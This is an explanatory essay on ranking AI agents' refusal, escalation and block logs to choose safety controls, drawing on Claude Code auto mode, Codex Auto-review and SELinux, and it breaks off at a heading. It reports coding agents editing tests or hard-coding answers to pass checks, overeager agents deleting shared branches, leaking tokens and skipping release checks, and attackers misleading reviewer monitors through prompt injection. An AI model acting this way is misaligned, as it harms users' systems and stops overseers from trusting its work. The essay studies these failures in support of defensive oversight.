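# Using AI agents' refusal and escalation logs to decide which safety controls to build

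## What the logs record and what the proposal assumes

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a database. An agent can delete files, leak a password or send money to the wrong account by mistake, whereas a chatbot's mistake produces a bad answer. Developers therefore put safety controls around their agents, meaning anything outside the model's own judgement that prevents, limits or catches a harmful action. There are many controls they could build, so they have to decide which to build first.

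In everyday use, AI agents sometimes decline a step, ask a person for permission or report a problem, and sometimes a control stops them. Each of these events can leave a log entry. One proposal for deciding which safety controls to build is to sort the entries into groups and build controls for the largest groups first. How well this can work depends a good deal on what gets logged, so it helps to look first at one agent doing one job.

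### One task, from request to log

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to find out why a test fails, fix the problem and upload the fix to the team's shared code repository. The agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to do things like edit a file or run a command. The software around the model may or may not carry out each request. The programmer is using "auto mode", for which Anthropic documents a fixed order of decisions.

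The software first compares the call with rules that the programmer or the employer has written. An allow rule lets the call through, and a deny rule stops it. An ask rule brings up a permission prompt, a question that a person has to answer before the call runs. If no rule matches, the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without further checks, except in a few protected locations. Almost everything else goes to a reviewer model, a separate AI model that judges whether a proposed action should run.

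The agent opens the failing test and edits two files, and nobody reviews either step. It then finds that a program is missing and proposes to download an installation script and run it immediately. The reviewer model stops this because Anthropic's default list of actions to stop includes downloading and executing code, as well as mass deletion in cloud storage and deployments to live systems. This is a block, which means that a safety control stopped an action the agent tried to take. The agent receives a reason, usually the name of the matching rule, and looks for another way. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, would have paused auto mode and brought back the permission prompts. When the repair is ready, the team's ask rule for uploads prompts the programmer, who approves the upload.

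The model itself could also have declined to continue, with no rule or reviewer involved, which is called a refusal. It might have done this if the job had turned out to involve an attack on another company's network.

Claude Code can export a record of all this. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, it writes an entry for each permission decision with the tool's name, the answer (accept or reject) and the source of the answer. The programmer's approval of the upload appears as a one-time yes from a user. The two file edits also appear as accepted, but their source is "config", a label that covers project settings, personal rules, company policy, the permission mode and tools that Anthropic treats as inherently safe. The entry doesn't show which one applied. Only actions that ran have a result entry, which records their duration and whether they succeeded. The entry for a rejected shell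 command leaves out the command unless an administrator has switched on detailed logging.

Claude Code logs a refusal event when the model's response ends with a formal refusal signal. The event can carry one of four categories, including "cyber" and "bio". If a fallback model then receives the same request and also refuses, one turn produces two events. An agent that writes in an ordinary reply that it would rather not delete a table doesn't send this signal. Claude Code records that reply in a general response event and redacts the text by default.

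Details like these affect any count based on the logs. If a programmer in an interactive session answers a prompt with "yes, and don't ask again", the log shows one approval by a user and records every later call of the same kind as "config". The prompts stop, although the situation comes up as often as before. When a reviewer model fails to return a usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action, but Anthropic notes that the denial does not appear in the user's list of recent denials.

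The escalation log is only part of such an export. It records refusals, escalations and blocks, with the decision that followed each, so it does not include the two file edits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the agent's standing limits and ran without review. The agent asked to go beyond those limits 720 times, and a reviewer model approved 713 of the requests and denied 7. After a denial, the agent found a safer way on its own in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The escalation log for those 10,000 actions would therefore hold about 720 entries, and 99% of them would be requests the reviewer model approved.

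### What counts as an escalation

In the Codex snapshot, an escalation is a request to leave the sandbox. The sandbox is a set of technical limits on what the agent can do, such as which folders it can write to and whether it can reach the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox from the approval policy, which determines when the agent has to ask for approval. Requests go to a person or a reviewer model. Under OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer returns a decision with a rationale, and after a denial the agent has to find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user.

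Other researchers use "escalation" to mean a report that something is wrong. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave coding agents a tool for reporting a problem to an independent authority instead of carrying on. The programming tasks had faulty tests, which rejected correct solutions or contained wrong data. An agent given such a task may cheat by writing the expected answers into its program or editing the test. Across eight models, cheating fell from 23.6% of runs to 15.0% with the reporting tool alone, and to 5.3% when the agents also had a written policy against cheating.

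In both uses, an agent escalates when it hands a decision or a problem to a person or a separate reviewer instead of acting. A permission prompt counts, even if a rule forced the agent to ask and it had no doubts. "Escalation" has another use in computer security, where "privilege escalation" means that a program or an intruder gains system rights it should not have, which is itself a harm and close to the opposite of asking.

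The controls a developer might build in response are fairly familiar. OpenAI (2026), describing how it runs Codex on its own systems, lists sandboxes, approvals (with or without a reviewer model), rules that allow or block particular commands, and settings that employees cannot override. Its network policy lets the agent reach expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* covers automated monitoring, which follows an agent as it works and can halt it or call in a person. Developers layer these controls because no single one catches every kind of failure.

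### The proposal and its four premises

Written out as a procedure, the proposal has five steps.

1. Collect the refusals, escalations and blocks from some period of real use, each with the decision that followed.
2. Group them by situation type. Two entries belong to the same type if the same control would address both.
3. Count the entries of each type.
4. Rank the types by their counts. This is the frequency ranking.
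5. Build a control for the type at the top, then for the next one, and so on until the time or money runs out.

Suppose a month of logs contains 400 prompts about unfamiliar websites, 90 blocked deletions and 3 refusals to copy customer records. The developer would work on the network policy first, then on deletion protection, and on customer records last, if at all.

The logs are attractive because their entries come from real work on real systems, so nobody has to imagine in advance what an agent will run into. Collecting them takes little extra work, since the software writes them anyway. New entries arrive every day, so the ranking can follow changes in how people use the agent. Some entries are also informative. In Gomez's experiment, the agents' reports raised the share of faulty tests detected by 10.1 percentage points over what monitoring of the agents' visible reasoning had found.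 When agents made a report, it identified the fault correctly 99.4% of the time, compared with 85.8% for monitoring. But every task on which agents had the reporting tool contained a fault, so the 99.4% figure doesn't show how often agents report faults that aren't there.

For the procedure to pick the right controls, four things have to be true.

1. *Coverage.* Risky situations reach the log. This is false if agents often take risky steps without refusing, asking or running into a control.
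2. *Meaning.* An entry shows which control is missing. This is false if entries that look alike can come from a real danger, a badly written rule or an overcautious model.
3. *Ranking.* The counts track the harm that a control would prevent. This is false if rare situations do most of the damage, or if some situations produce entries much more readily than others.
4. *Stability.* The other premises stay true once the developer uses the ranking. This is false if new controls, or the people and agents who adapt to them, change what enters the log.

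If all four premises hold, a control for the type with the most entries would prevent the most harm, so the developer should build it first. Some controls cost more than others, but dividing by cost would account for this without changing the rest of the argument. If a premise fails, the ranking may still have other uses, but it isn't clear that it can guide this decision.

None of the premises can be taken for granted. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described in online forums, classed 4.2% of them as "under-escalation", where the agent took a consequential step without asking, and only 1.2% as cases where the agent asked although it already had instructions to proceed. Forum complaints are not a random sample, and somebody who has lost files is probably more likely to post than somebody annoyed by a prompt. But by definition, no prompt appeared in the under-escalation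 cases, so escalation logs would miss them. Trębacz and colleagues found a related gap in OpenAI's internal traffic, which they write "undersamples the long tail of possibly dangerous scenarios", so they added synthetic cases to test their reviewer model.

The meaning premise may not hold for the most ordinary entries. Anthropic advises users that repeated denials for the same destination usually mean the reviewer model lacks context about their company's systems. The remedy is to add the destination to a list of trusted ones. So a large group of blocks may be a reason to loosen an existing control, whereas under the procedure the developer would build a new one.

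Process mining, which reconstructs how organisations work from their event logs, has faced the same difficulty for longer. In *From Event Logs to Governed Action*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call such logs "partial, policy-shaped traces" and note that the same event label can mean routine progress in one organisation and a compliance violation in another. They also expect the data to shift once agents start recommending changes, because workers and partner organisations adapt, which is the concern with the stability premise. The paper is a research agenda that gives reasons to expect these problems but doesn't measure their size.

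### What researchers do with agent logs now

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies, published between 2024 and August 2026, on how to record what agents do, organize the records and extract findings from them. The studies that extract findings aim to detect abnormal runs, diagnose why a run failed, assess how well a run went, or test security and privacy. These four aims do not include choosing safety controls on the basis of refusals or escalations.

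Wang and colleagues found that most logging systems keep an agent's inputs, outputs and timings, but few keep the permissions under which it acted. Their survey describes three that do. Later analysis cannot faithfully restore what the log left out, and it is hard to say which control was missing without knowing what the agent was allowed to do. The survey also covers CapChain, a system that removes private details from messages between agents and records each removal. Wang and colleagues caution against reading the number of removals as the amount of leakage prevented, and a count of blocks could be misread in the same way.

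The methods most similar to the proposal learn from failures. AgentFixer, another system in the survey, pools failed runs and diagnoses of their causes, finds recurring patterns, and recommends changes, starting with the most troublesome agents. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a method that takes failed coding runs that reviewers have already examined, turns recurring patterns into rules, merges overlapping rules, and activates only those relevant to the current instruction. *AIR* (2026) describes a method in which an agent can write a new rule after a single incident, based on the risky pattern behind it. The software then checks the agent's later plans against that rule before any tool runs. Entries in an escalation log, by contrast, are often about actions that never ran, so we can only guess whether those actions would have done any harm.

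No published study tests the whole procedure, from collecting refusals and escalations to building the top-ranked control and checking whether harm went down. The last step is the hardest to do from logs. Most of the diagnostic methods in the survey infer the cause of a failure from recorded runs, and Wang and colleagues point out that this can identify a plausible cause without showing that changing it would have altered the outcome. A few methods test the change directly. DoVer, for example, edits the suspect message or plan and reruns the rest of the task. This works only if the task can be rerun, which may rule out the irreversible actions that developers would most want to test.

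## From a log entry to a requirement

Software companies were using usage records to decide what to build long before they had AI agents. Requirements engineering, the field that studies such decisions, covers how developers find out what a system should do, describe it precisely enough to build and test, and check the result. A requirement is one statement in such a description, for example "a user can restore a deleted file for 30 days". Under the proposal, entries in an escalation log would lead to requirements for safety controls. This depends on the meaning premise, that an entry shows which control is missing.

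### Requirements from usage data

Developers used to get their requirements mainly from interviews, workshops and written specifications. In *Toward Data-Driven Requirements Engineering* (2016), Maalej, Nayebi and colleagues noted that users were sending comments through app stores and social media while vendors collected large amounts of usage data, error logs and sensor data. They saw a shift towards using data to identify and prioritise requirements. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026), Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues describe data-driven requirements engineering, the branch that resulted, as a complement to what customers and other stakeholders know. Its sources include user feedback, issue reports, code repositories and developers' discussions.

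The field distinguishes explicit from implicit feedback. *User Feedback in Continuous Software Engineering* (Tkalich, Klotins and colleagues, 2024) defines feedback as explicit when users know they are telling developers something in order to change the product, as in an interview or a bug report. Feedback is implicit when developers gather it from what users do, such as clicks, or from error records.

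By this standard, an escalation log holds mostly implicit feedback. An agent asks to leave its sandbox to finish a task, not to get the sandbox redesigned, and a block is a by-product of an attempted action. The reports in Gomez's experiment were closer to explicit feedback, since the agents had a tool made for reporting faults and nearly all their reports identified the real fault. A permission request, by contrast, may describe only the proposed action and not the problem that led to it.

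Studies of software companies suggest that implicit feedback seldom leads to new requirements. Johanssen, Kleebaum and colleagues (2019), in *How do Practitioners Capture and Utilize User Feedback during Continuous Software Engineering?*, held 20 interviews at 17 companies. Practitioners in all 20 relied on explicit feedback, and in eight they also used implicit feedback. Many applied it to support inquiries and bug fixes. Only one practitioner mentioned that user feedback could reveal the need for a new feature, and in eight interviews practitioners gave no reason for collecting feedback. Tkalich and colleagues, citing this study, write that "most" implicit feedback serves inquiries and bug fixes, which is a little stronger than the original.

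These findings describe habits, and some companies do more with their data. Tkalich and colleagues studied 13 products, including an online rehabilitation service whose team had measured the use of every function from the first day. The team used the figures to decide which functions to prioritise and which to drop, but all of those functions already existed. A control that nobody has built produces no blocks, just as an unbuilt feature produces no clicks.

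Johanssen and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether software meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification is what users need. They found that practitioners used feedback mostly for verification. A log of blocks also suits verification, because a developer can use it to check whether a network rule stops the sites it is supposed to stop. Choosing which control to build next is a question of validation, and there is less research on using logs for that. *A systematic mapping study on crowdsourced requirements engineering* (2019) covers 44 papers and found a strong focus on users' comments rather than application logs.

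Turning a log entry into a requirement is difficult partly because records of behaviour leave out the reasons for it. The product manager of a meme generator told Tkalich and colleagues that working with usage data was like seeing "only shadows". The team behind a journey planner thought a rise in downloads meant a marketing campaign was working, but later found that a bot had probably downloaded the app. Several teams therefore showed users the data or asked them what they had been trying to do.

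### Five steps from entry to control

Suppose an employee asks an agent to write a sales report and put it on the company's internal drive. The upload fails, and the agent proposes uploading the file to a public file-sharing site instead. The company's network policy requires approval for unfamiliar sites, so the request goes to a reviewer model, which denies it. A developer needs five steps to turn the log entry for this denial into a control.

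1. *Entry.* The agent asked to send a file to a public site, and the reviewer model said no.
2. *Cause.* Something led the agent to ask. The failed upload is the obvious candidate, but the escalation log doesn't contain it, because the agent was allowed to use the drive and so nobody refused, escalated or blocked anything. A fuller record would show the failure, though perhaps not whether the drive was full, the agent's password had expired or the sandbox had cut the agent off.
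3. *Need.* The employee wanted something from the upload. Perhaps colleagues had to read the report. Perhaps a client outside the company had to receive it, in which case the internal drive was the wrong place from the start.
4. *Requirement.* The developer turns the need into a statement that somebody can test. "Agents can deliver files to colleagues when the main drive is down" would do, and so would "no company file reaches a site the company has not approved".
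5. *Control.* The developer picks a setting, rule or piece of software that meets the requirement.

At least four remedies fit the entry, depending on how the developer fills in the middle steps.

| Supposed problem | Requirement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The internal drive is out of order | Agents can save files to the drive | Repair the drive |
| Staff have no approved way to send files to clients | Agents can send files through a service the company trusts | Add an approved destination |
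| A reviewer might approve such an upload next time | No company file goes to a public file-sharing site | Block public sites outright |
| The agent looks for a way round when something fails | The agent stops and reports a failed upload | Retrain the agent |

Of these four changes, only blocking public sites adds a new safety control. Repairing the drive is maintenance, adding an approved destination loosens the existing policy, and retraining changes the model. A company could well do all four. If it only repairs the drive, the entries will stop, but the agent will still turn to a public site whenever an upload fails. A developer who tracks the number of entries would then think the problem had gone away.

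Experiments with coding agents give some support to both repair and retraining. Gomez cites EvilGenie, a set of programming problems on which agents can easily cheat. Cheating was concentrated on problems with defective checkers or test data, which suggests fixing the agents' environment first. In ImpossibleBench, a set of deliberately impossible tasks, leading models cheated up to 76% of the time, and stronger models generally cheated more. So models react differently to the same kind of fault, and repairing faults one at a time would not change that.

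More data would help with some of the steps. The failed upload, the agent's permissions and the employee's original request would often be enough to identify the cause, although few logging systems keep permissions. Understanding the need may take a conversation with the employee. Setting the requirement is partly a decision about how much risk the company will accept in return for convenience, and the company has to make that decision whatever the log contains.

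### Loosening a control or adding one

Of the four remedies, adding a destination lets the agent do more, while blocking public sites restricts it. An escalation log mixes cases that need each kind of change, because a control leaves the same sort of entry whether it interrupts harmless work or stops a dangerous action.

If 380 of the 400 prompts about unfamiliar websites in the earlier month of logs concerned technical documentation, the developer should probably add those pages to the list of allowed sites. If 380 concerned attempts to send company files to strangers, the developer should block the route they used. The frequency ranking would put this group first in both cases and lead to the same recommendation.

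Let *h* be the number of entries in which a control interrupted harmless work, and *d* the number in which it interrupted something dangerous. The log gives the developer only the total, *h* + *d*. Removing the control would avoid *h* interruptions but let *d* dangerous actions through, so the developer needs to know the two numbers separately and roughly what each kind of event costs. If an interruption costs $2 of somebody's time and a dangerous upload costs $1,000 on average, then with 380 harmless entries and 20 dangerous ones the control saves $20,000 and wastes $760. It is worth keeping even though 95% of its entries are false alarms. A narrower exception for the documentation pages would be better still, but to write it the developer has to know which entries were harmless and which were dangerous.

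The kind of entry gives some indication of whether a control is missing. A block shows that a control exists and worked on that occasion, so it is weak evidence of a missing control at that point, even if the action was dangerous. In a refusal, the model's own judgement stopped the action, and there may have been no control to catch it if a different model had gone ahead. Refusals therefore point most directly to a missing control, provided the model wasn't simply being overcautious.

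The decision recorded with an escalation isn't enough to show whether the agent's limits should be widened. In the snapshot of OpenAI's coding agent, the reviewer model approved nearly every request, but each approval covered a single action, with one file and one destination. A standing permission would also cover files and occasions that nobody has reviewed, so it could be a mistake even if every approval was correct.

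App developers already do something very like the proposal. In *Release early, release often, and watch your users' emotions*, Martens and Maalej (2019) advise them to extract bug reports from reviews, cluster them and quickly fix the bugs that users report most often. They base their lessons on release histories and reviews of several popular apps, and don't claim that these hold generally. In one month, nearly all WhatsApp reviewers complained about a storage bug. An update fixed it a week later, and the complaints became less frequent.

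Counting the reports in a cluster makes sense for bugs because everyone who reports a bug wants it fixed, so the count roughly measures how many people want the same change. But two entries in an escalation log can involve the same tool, site and rule and still require opposite changes.

### How grouping changes the ranking

A ranking also depends on how the entries are divided into situation types. Defining a type by the control that would address it is sensible but somewhat circular here, because the developer groups the entries to find out which control to build, yet has to know which control would help before grouping them. In practice, people will probably group by what each entry contains, such as the tool, the destination or the rule that matched.

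The definition also allows more than one control for the same request. Either a list of approved websites or a filter that inspects outgoing data would deal with a request to upload a file to a sharing site. The list would group that request with every other request for an unfamiliar site, while the filter would group it with refusals to copy customer records.

The same invented month of logs shows how much this can matter. Suppose the 400 website prompts consist of 85 package downloads, 80 documentation pages, 75 programming forums, 70 file-sharing sites, 50 text-sharing sites and 40 others. The table ranks the month's 493 entries in three ways.

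| Way of grouping | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unfamiliar websites together | Websites, 400 | Deletions, 90 | Customer records, 3 |
| Websites split by kind | Deletions, 90 | Package downloads, 85 | Documentation pages, 80 |
| File sharing, text sharing and customer records merged as "data leaving the company" | Data leaving, 123 | Deletions, 90 | Package downloads, 85 |

Splitting the websites moves deletions from second place to first, although the number of deletions stays the same. Merging moves the three refusals about customer records from the bottom of the list into the top group. Each grouping is defensible, and a developer who already favours a control could find one that puts it first, perhaps without noticing.

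Very broad groups can also hide the details a developer needs. In *Requirements Intelligence with OpenReq Analytics*, Stanik and Maalej (2019) describe a tool that sorts app reviews and tweets into problem reports, inquiries and irrelevant messages. They acknowledge that these categories don't show which feature causes a problem. They left clustering similar messages, to estimate how many users share a problem, for future work. "Unfamiliar website" is a similar category, broad enough to cover many log entries but too vague to show a developer what to build.

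Language models can now do much of the sorting, but people still have to define the categories. Dąbrowski and colleagues tested models on several requirements tasks, including classifying user requests, and found that performance ranged from moderate to high depending on the task, with no model consistently the best. Stanik and Maalej warn that a classifier can get worse as a product gains features, so their tool asks developers to correct the cases it is least certain about. These corrections make it more likely that an entry is put in the right category, but someone still has to decide whether file-sharing sites belong with documentation pages or with customer records.

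### A precedent in SELinux

Since at least 2010, system administrators have had a tool, audit2allow, that turns log entries into rules for a security control. It works with SELinux, a Linux security system that restricts what each program can do, on top of the ordinary file permissions. An SELinux policy lists which programs can perform which operations on which files, based on labels attached to the programs and files. SELinux denies anything the policy doesn't allow and normally logs the denial. Audit2allow reads these entries and writes rules that might have let the denied operations succeed.

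So audit2allow suggests loosening the policy after a denial, while the proposal calls for another control after a block. Both fix the response before anyone has looked at the log entry.

The rules can also be much broader than the events behind them. In an example from Red Hat's Linux guide *Fixing Problems*, SELinux stopped a program called certwatch from writing to one directory, named "cache". The rule that audit2allow generates lets certwatch write to every directory with the same label. Red Hat tells readers not to use the example on live systems. In the manual page *audit2allow*, Srivastava and Walsh (2010) advise users to check that the permitted operations pose no security threat. They often prefer a narrower change, such as a new label, to "blindly implementing the sometimes broad changes" that the tool recommends.

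Sometimes the right response to a denial is to leave permissions unchanged. Programs often request more access than they need, and the resulting denials do no harm. For these cases, Srivastava and Walsh suggest a "dontaudit" rule, which makes SELinux keep denying the access but stop logging the denials. Such rules are common in the standard policy. Red Hat points out that they make troubleshooting harder because some denials never appear in the log. They would also distort a ranking of denials by frequency, because the counts would leave out any that someone had already chosen to silence.

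In another example from Red Hat, SELinux stops a web server from reading a file's status information. A diagnostic program, sealert, suggests three remedies and gives each a confidence score. Restoring the file's default label scores 92.2, relabelling the file as public content scores 7.83, and allowing the access with a new rule scores 1.41. The file had a label meant for a different service. Sealert can suggest restoring the default label because the system records the default for that location, and the file's current label doesn't match it.

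An agent's log could support the same kind of diagnosis if the developer had a comparable record of the intended setup, such as a list of approved destinations and the permissions for each task. In the sales report example, the record could show that the agent was supposed to have access to the internal drive and had lost it. It would help less with the client who had no approved way to receive files, because the record itself would be incomplete.

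Red Hat's current guidance, *Troubleshooting problems related to SELinux*, tells administrators not to make audit2allow their first option. They should first look for a wrong label, and then for a change in a program's configuration that nobody passed on to SELinux. The policy may also be missing a rule, or the program may have a bug. If a program requests major security privileges, an attacker may have taken it over, and Red Hat recommends inspecting it with intrusion detection tools. Running audit2allow on that denial could give the attacker the access that SELinux refused.

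## How Anthropic and OpenAI have used these logs

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI use their own company's coding agent for everyday work, so both companies can collect refusals, escalations and blocks from real projects. In spring 2026 each company released a reviewer model that answers most permission requests in place of the user. Anthropic's is part of Claude Code's auto mode, and OpenAI's is called Codex Auto-review. The two reviewers are the best-documented cases of developers using agent logs to shape a safety control.

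### Approval fatigue

Both companies learned from usage data that an existing control, the permission prompt, was working badly. Claude Code users were approving 93% of prompts in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and 97% by August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, but only 3% of single commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them. The high approval rate for commands could also mean that the agent mostly asks to do harmless things, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The comparison with plans isn't decisive, since users can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger.

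Many users also get rid of the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allows certain shell commands, and many of these rules let the agent run any Python script or the like, which in practice lets it do almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that begins with "python". One employee's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the safeguards off.

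These rules also keep the commands out of the escalation log. A developer who only ranked the prompts by subject could easily have missed the problem, because it was with the prompting itself. Anthropic and OpenAI noticed it by looking at overall approval rates and people's settings files.

### Anthropic's incident log

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which agents misbehaved. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to overeagerness, meaning the model took initiative in a way the user hadn't intended.

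An incident log can include events that an escalation log misses, because it relies on a person or a monitoring system noticing them, often afterwards. The agents went ahead with deleting the branches and uploading the token, so an escalation log would have recorded either event only if a prompt had appeared and somebody had approved it.

Anthropic has published five examples, adapted from this log, of what auto mode should stop.

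| Situation | What the agent did | Why auto mode should block it |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked it to clean up old branches | Issued a command to delete branches from the shared repository | The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer |
| A login failed partway through a task | Searched settings and configuration files for other access tokens | The tokens may be meant for a different task |
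| The user asked it to cancel "my job" | Chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | The job may belong to somebody else |
| It wanted to share a script for debugging | Prepared to post the script on an external site | The script may be confidential |
| A check failed before a software release | Tried again with an option that skips the check | The release could damage shared systems |

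In March the reviewer model had more than twenty default block rules, in four groups. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The five examples fit three of these groups, but none involves weakening security, such as by switching off logging or installing a backdoor. The rules against weakening security may come from general knowledge of how attackers behave, or from incidents that Anthropic hasn't described.

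Anthropic gives no counts for any type of incident and doesn't describe ranking them, but the log did influence where the effort went. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, honest mistakes, instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page (prompt injection), and a model that pursues goals of its own. It tuned the reviewer model to the first two because internal testing had produced specific examples of them. For prompt injection, it added a separate probe that scans what the agent reads and warns the agent about suspicious content. In March Anthropic was not seeing models pursue their own goals in practice, so a developer who relied only on examples would have had none on which to base a control for that risk.

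### How the reviewer model did on real actions

Anthropic tested the reviewer model on three sets of actions. The first had 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees. The second had 52 real overeager actions that an employee had denied or that were flagged later. The third had 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to places it shouldn't go.

The review has two stages. The first is a quick yes or no without reasoning, and it errs on the side of blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons through the same action before deciding.

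| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. To judge whether this is a good trade, Anthropic needed to know how often the reviewer would interrupt normal work, which required a record of normal work. That record is probably the most valuable thing logs contributed to the design.

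The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set is small because it includes only dangerous actions that Claude attempted in real sessions and that somebody caught and labeled, so it leaves out any that everybody overlooked. Anthropic ran these tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer. The default is now Claude Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, so the current rates may be different.

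Anthropic also read missed cases and found that, in most of those it examined, the reviewer model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes. If the agent then tried a force push, which can overwrite shared history, the reviewer would treat the request as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It could not have found this pattern by counting misses alone, because the pattern depends on what the user said earlier in the session.

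Counts of denials are also easy to misread because they can include false alarms. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at Gusto, a software company, included a denial, and calls this evidence that the reviewer model is doing real work. It may well be, but Gusto could see the same figure even if its agents never attempted anything dangerous. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 such actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

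### Comparing the reviewer model with people

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on how well people do the same job. An escalation log can't show this, because it records careless and well-judged approvals in the same way. So Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

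The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the reviewer model blocked 937 (89%). The model blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that the model had allowed. Neither stopped 110 of the commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The model's rate stayed the same throughout.

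The 13.6% may differ from the rate in ordinary work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work, but people who know they are being evaluated may also pay more attention than usual. These effects are less likely to explain the decline during sessions, because the environment didn't change. In a normal log, the 910 mistaken approvals would have looked like any others, and Anthropic could identify them only because it had planted the commands.

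Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured harm, where overwriting a scratch file would score 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, to separate an agent's mistake from a deletion that the user ordered. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained an action that scored 7 or more for harm and that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

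The grades add two facts that a count of entries lacks, but they don't make the comparison fair. Users choose their own mode, and some choose manual approval when a mistake would do serious harm. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Anthropic also recommends manual review for such high-stakes changes. Manual sessions may therefore include more work in which an error would score 7 or higher, which could explain some of the gap. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often its monitoring flags a session in either mode.

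### Attacks from outside testers

Anthropic went to outside testers for dangers that had not come up in its own sessions. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, along with recommendations. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer model, mainly by giving it more information about what it was protecting, such as whether a repository is public and the state of its files.

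Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

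The exercise used real sessions to make the setting realistic, but the dangerous actions were invented. It also involved changing a control and then checking on fresh cases whether the change helped, which is hard to do with logs alone. Half of the missed attacks still got through, but Anthropic has a rough estimate of how much the change helped.

A second outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex Auto-review. The reviewer model explains little of Claude's result, since attacks on recent Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. Trajectory Labs ran the test in July 2026, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the result.

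### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI had the same choice between interrupting people and letting agents run unchecked. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests in its snapshot of 10,000 actions, but with Auto-review the agent stopped to ask the user for only three of them. This fits Trębacz and colleagues' estimate that sessions now stop for approval roughly 200 times less often. The proportions depend on how a company sets up its sandbox.

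To test whether its reviewer model would get in people's way, OpenAI ran it on real requests that employees had approved in March 2026. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. This is a sensible test of convenience, but it would be a poor test of safety because people with approval fatigue also approve dangerous requests.

The same traffic was of little use for testing safety. At the snapshot's rate of 7 denials per 10,000 actions, OpenAI would have to log about 1.4 million actions to collect 1,000 denials, and some of those would be false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues therefore tested the reviewer on synthetic cases. It correctly denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations, and 99.3% of prompt injection attempts that involved running hostile code, stealing secrets or uploading files. The prompt injection rate fell to 90.2% when they added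 destructive deletions and data tampering, though they consider most of the additional misses too minor to matter.

Synthetic tests can be easier than real use. Anthropic's reviewer missed 5.7% of the synthetic leaks but 17% of the real overeager actions. These are different kinds of action, so the gap doesn't prove that synthetic cases are easier, but it is a reason not to assume that OpenAI's users will see the same 90.3% rate.

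Since the release, OpenAI has monitored how often the agent asks for more access, how often the reviewer approves or denies requests, how much delay it adds, how often users overrule it, and which commands it flags frequently. The last of these resembles the proposal's frequency ranking, but OpenAI lists it as a measure of friction. To find safety problems that might be missed, OpenAI runs separate campaigns in which people and AI models attack the system. In these campaigns, attackers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, which would have looked like normal approvals in a log.

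### Rules drafted from past sessions

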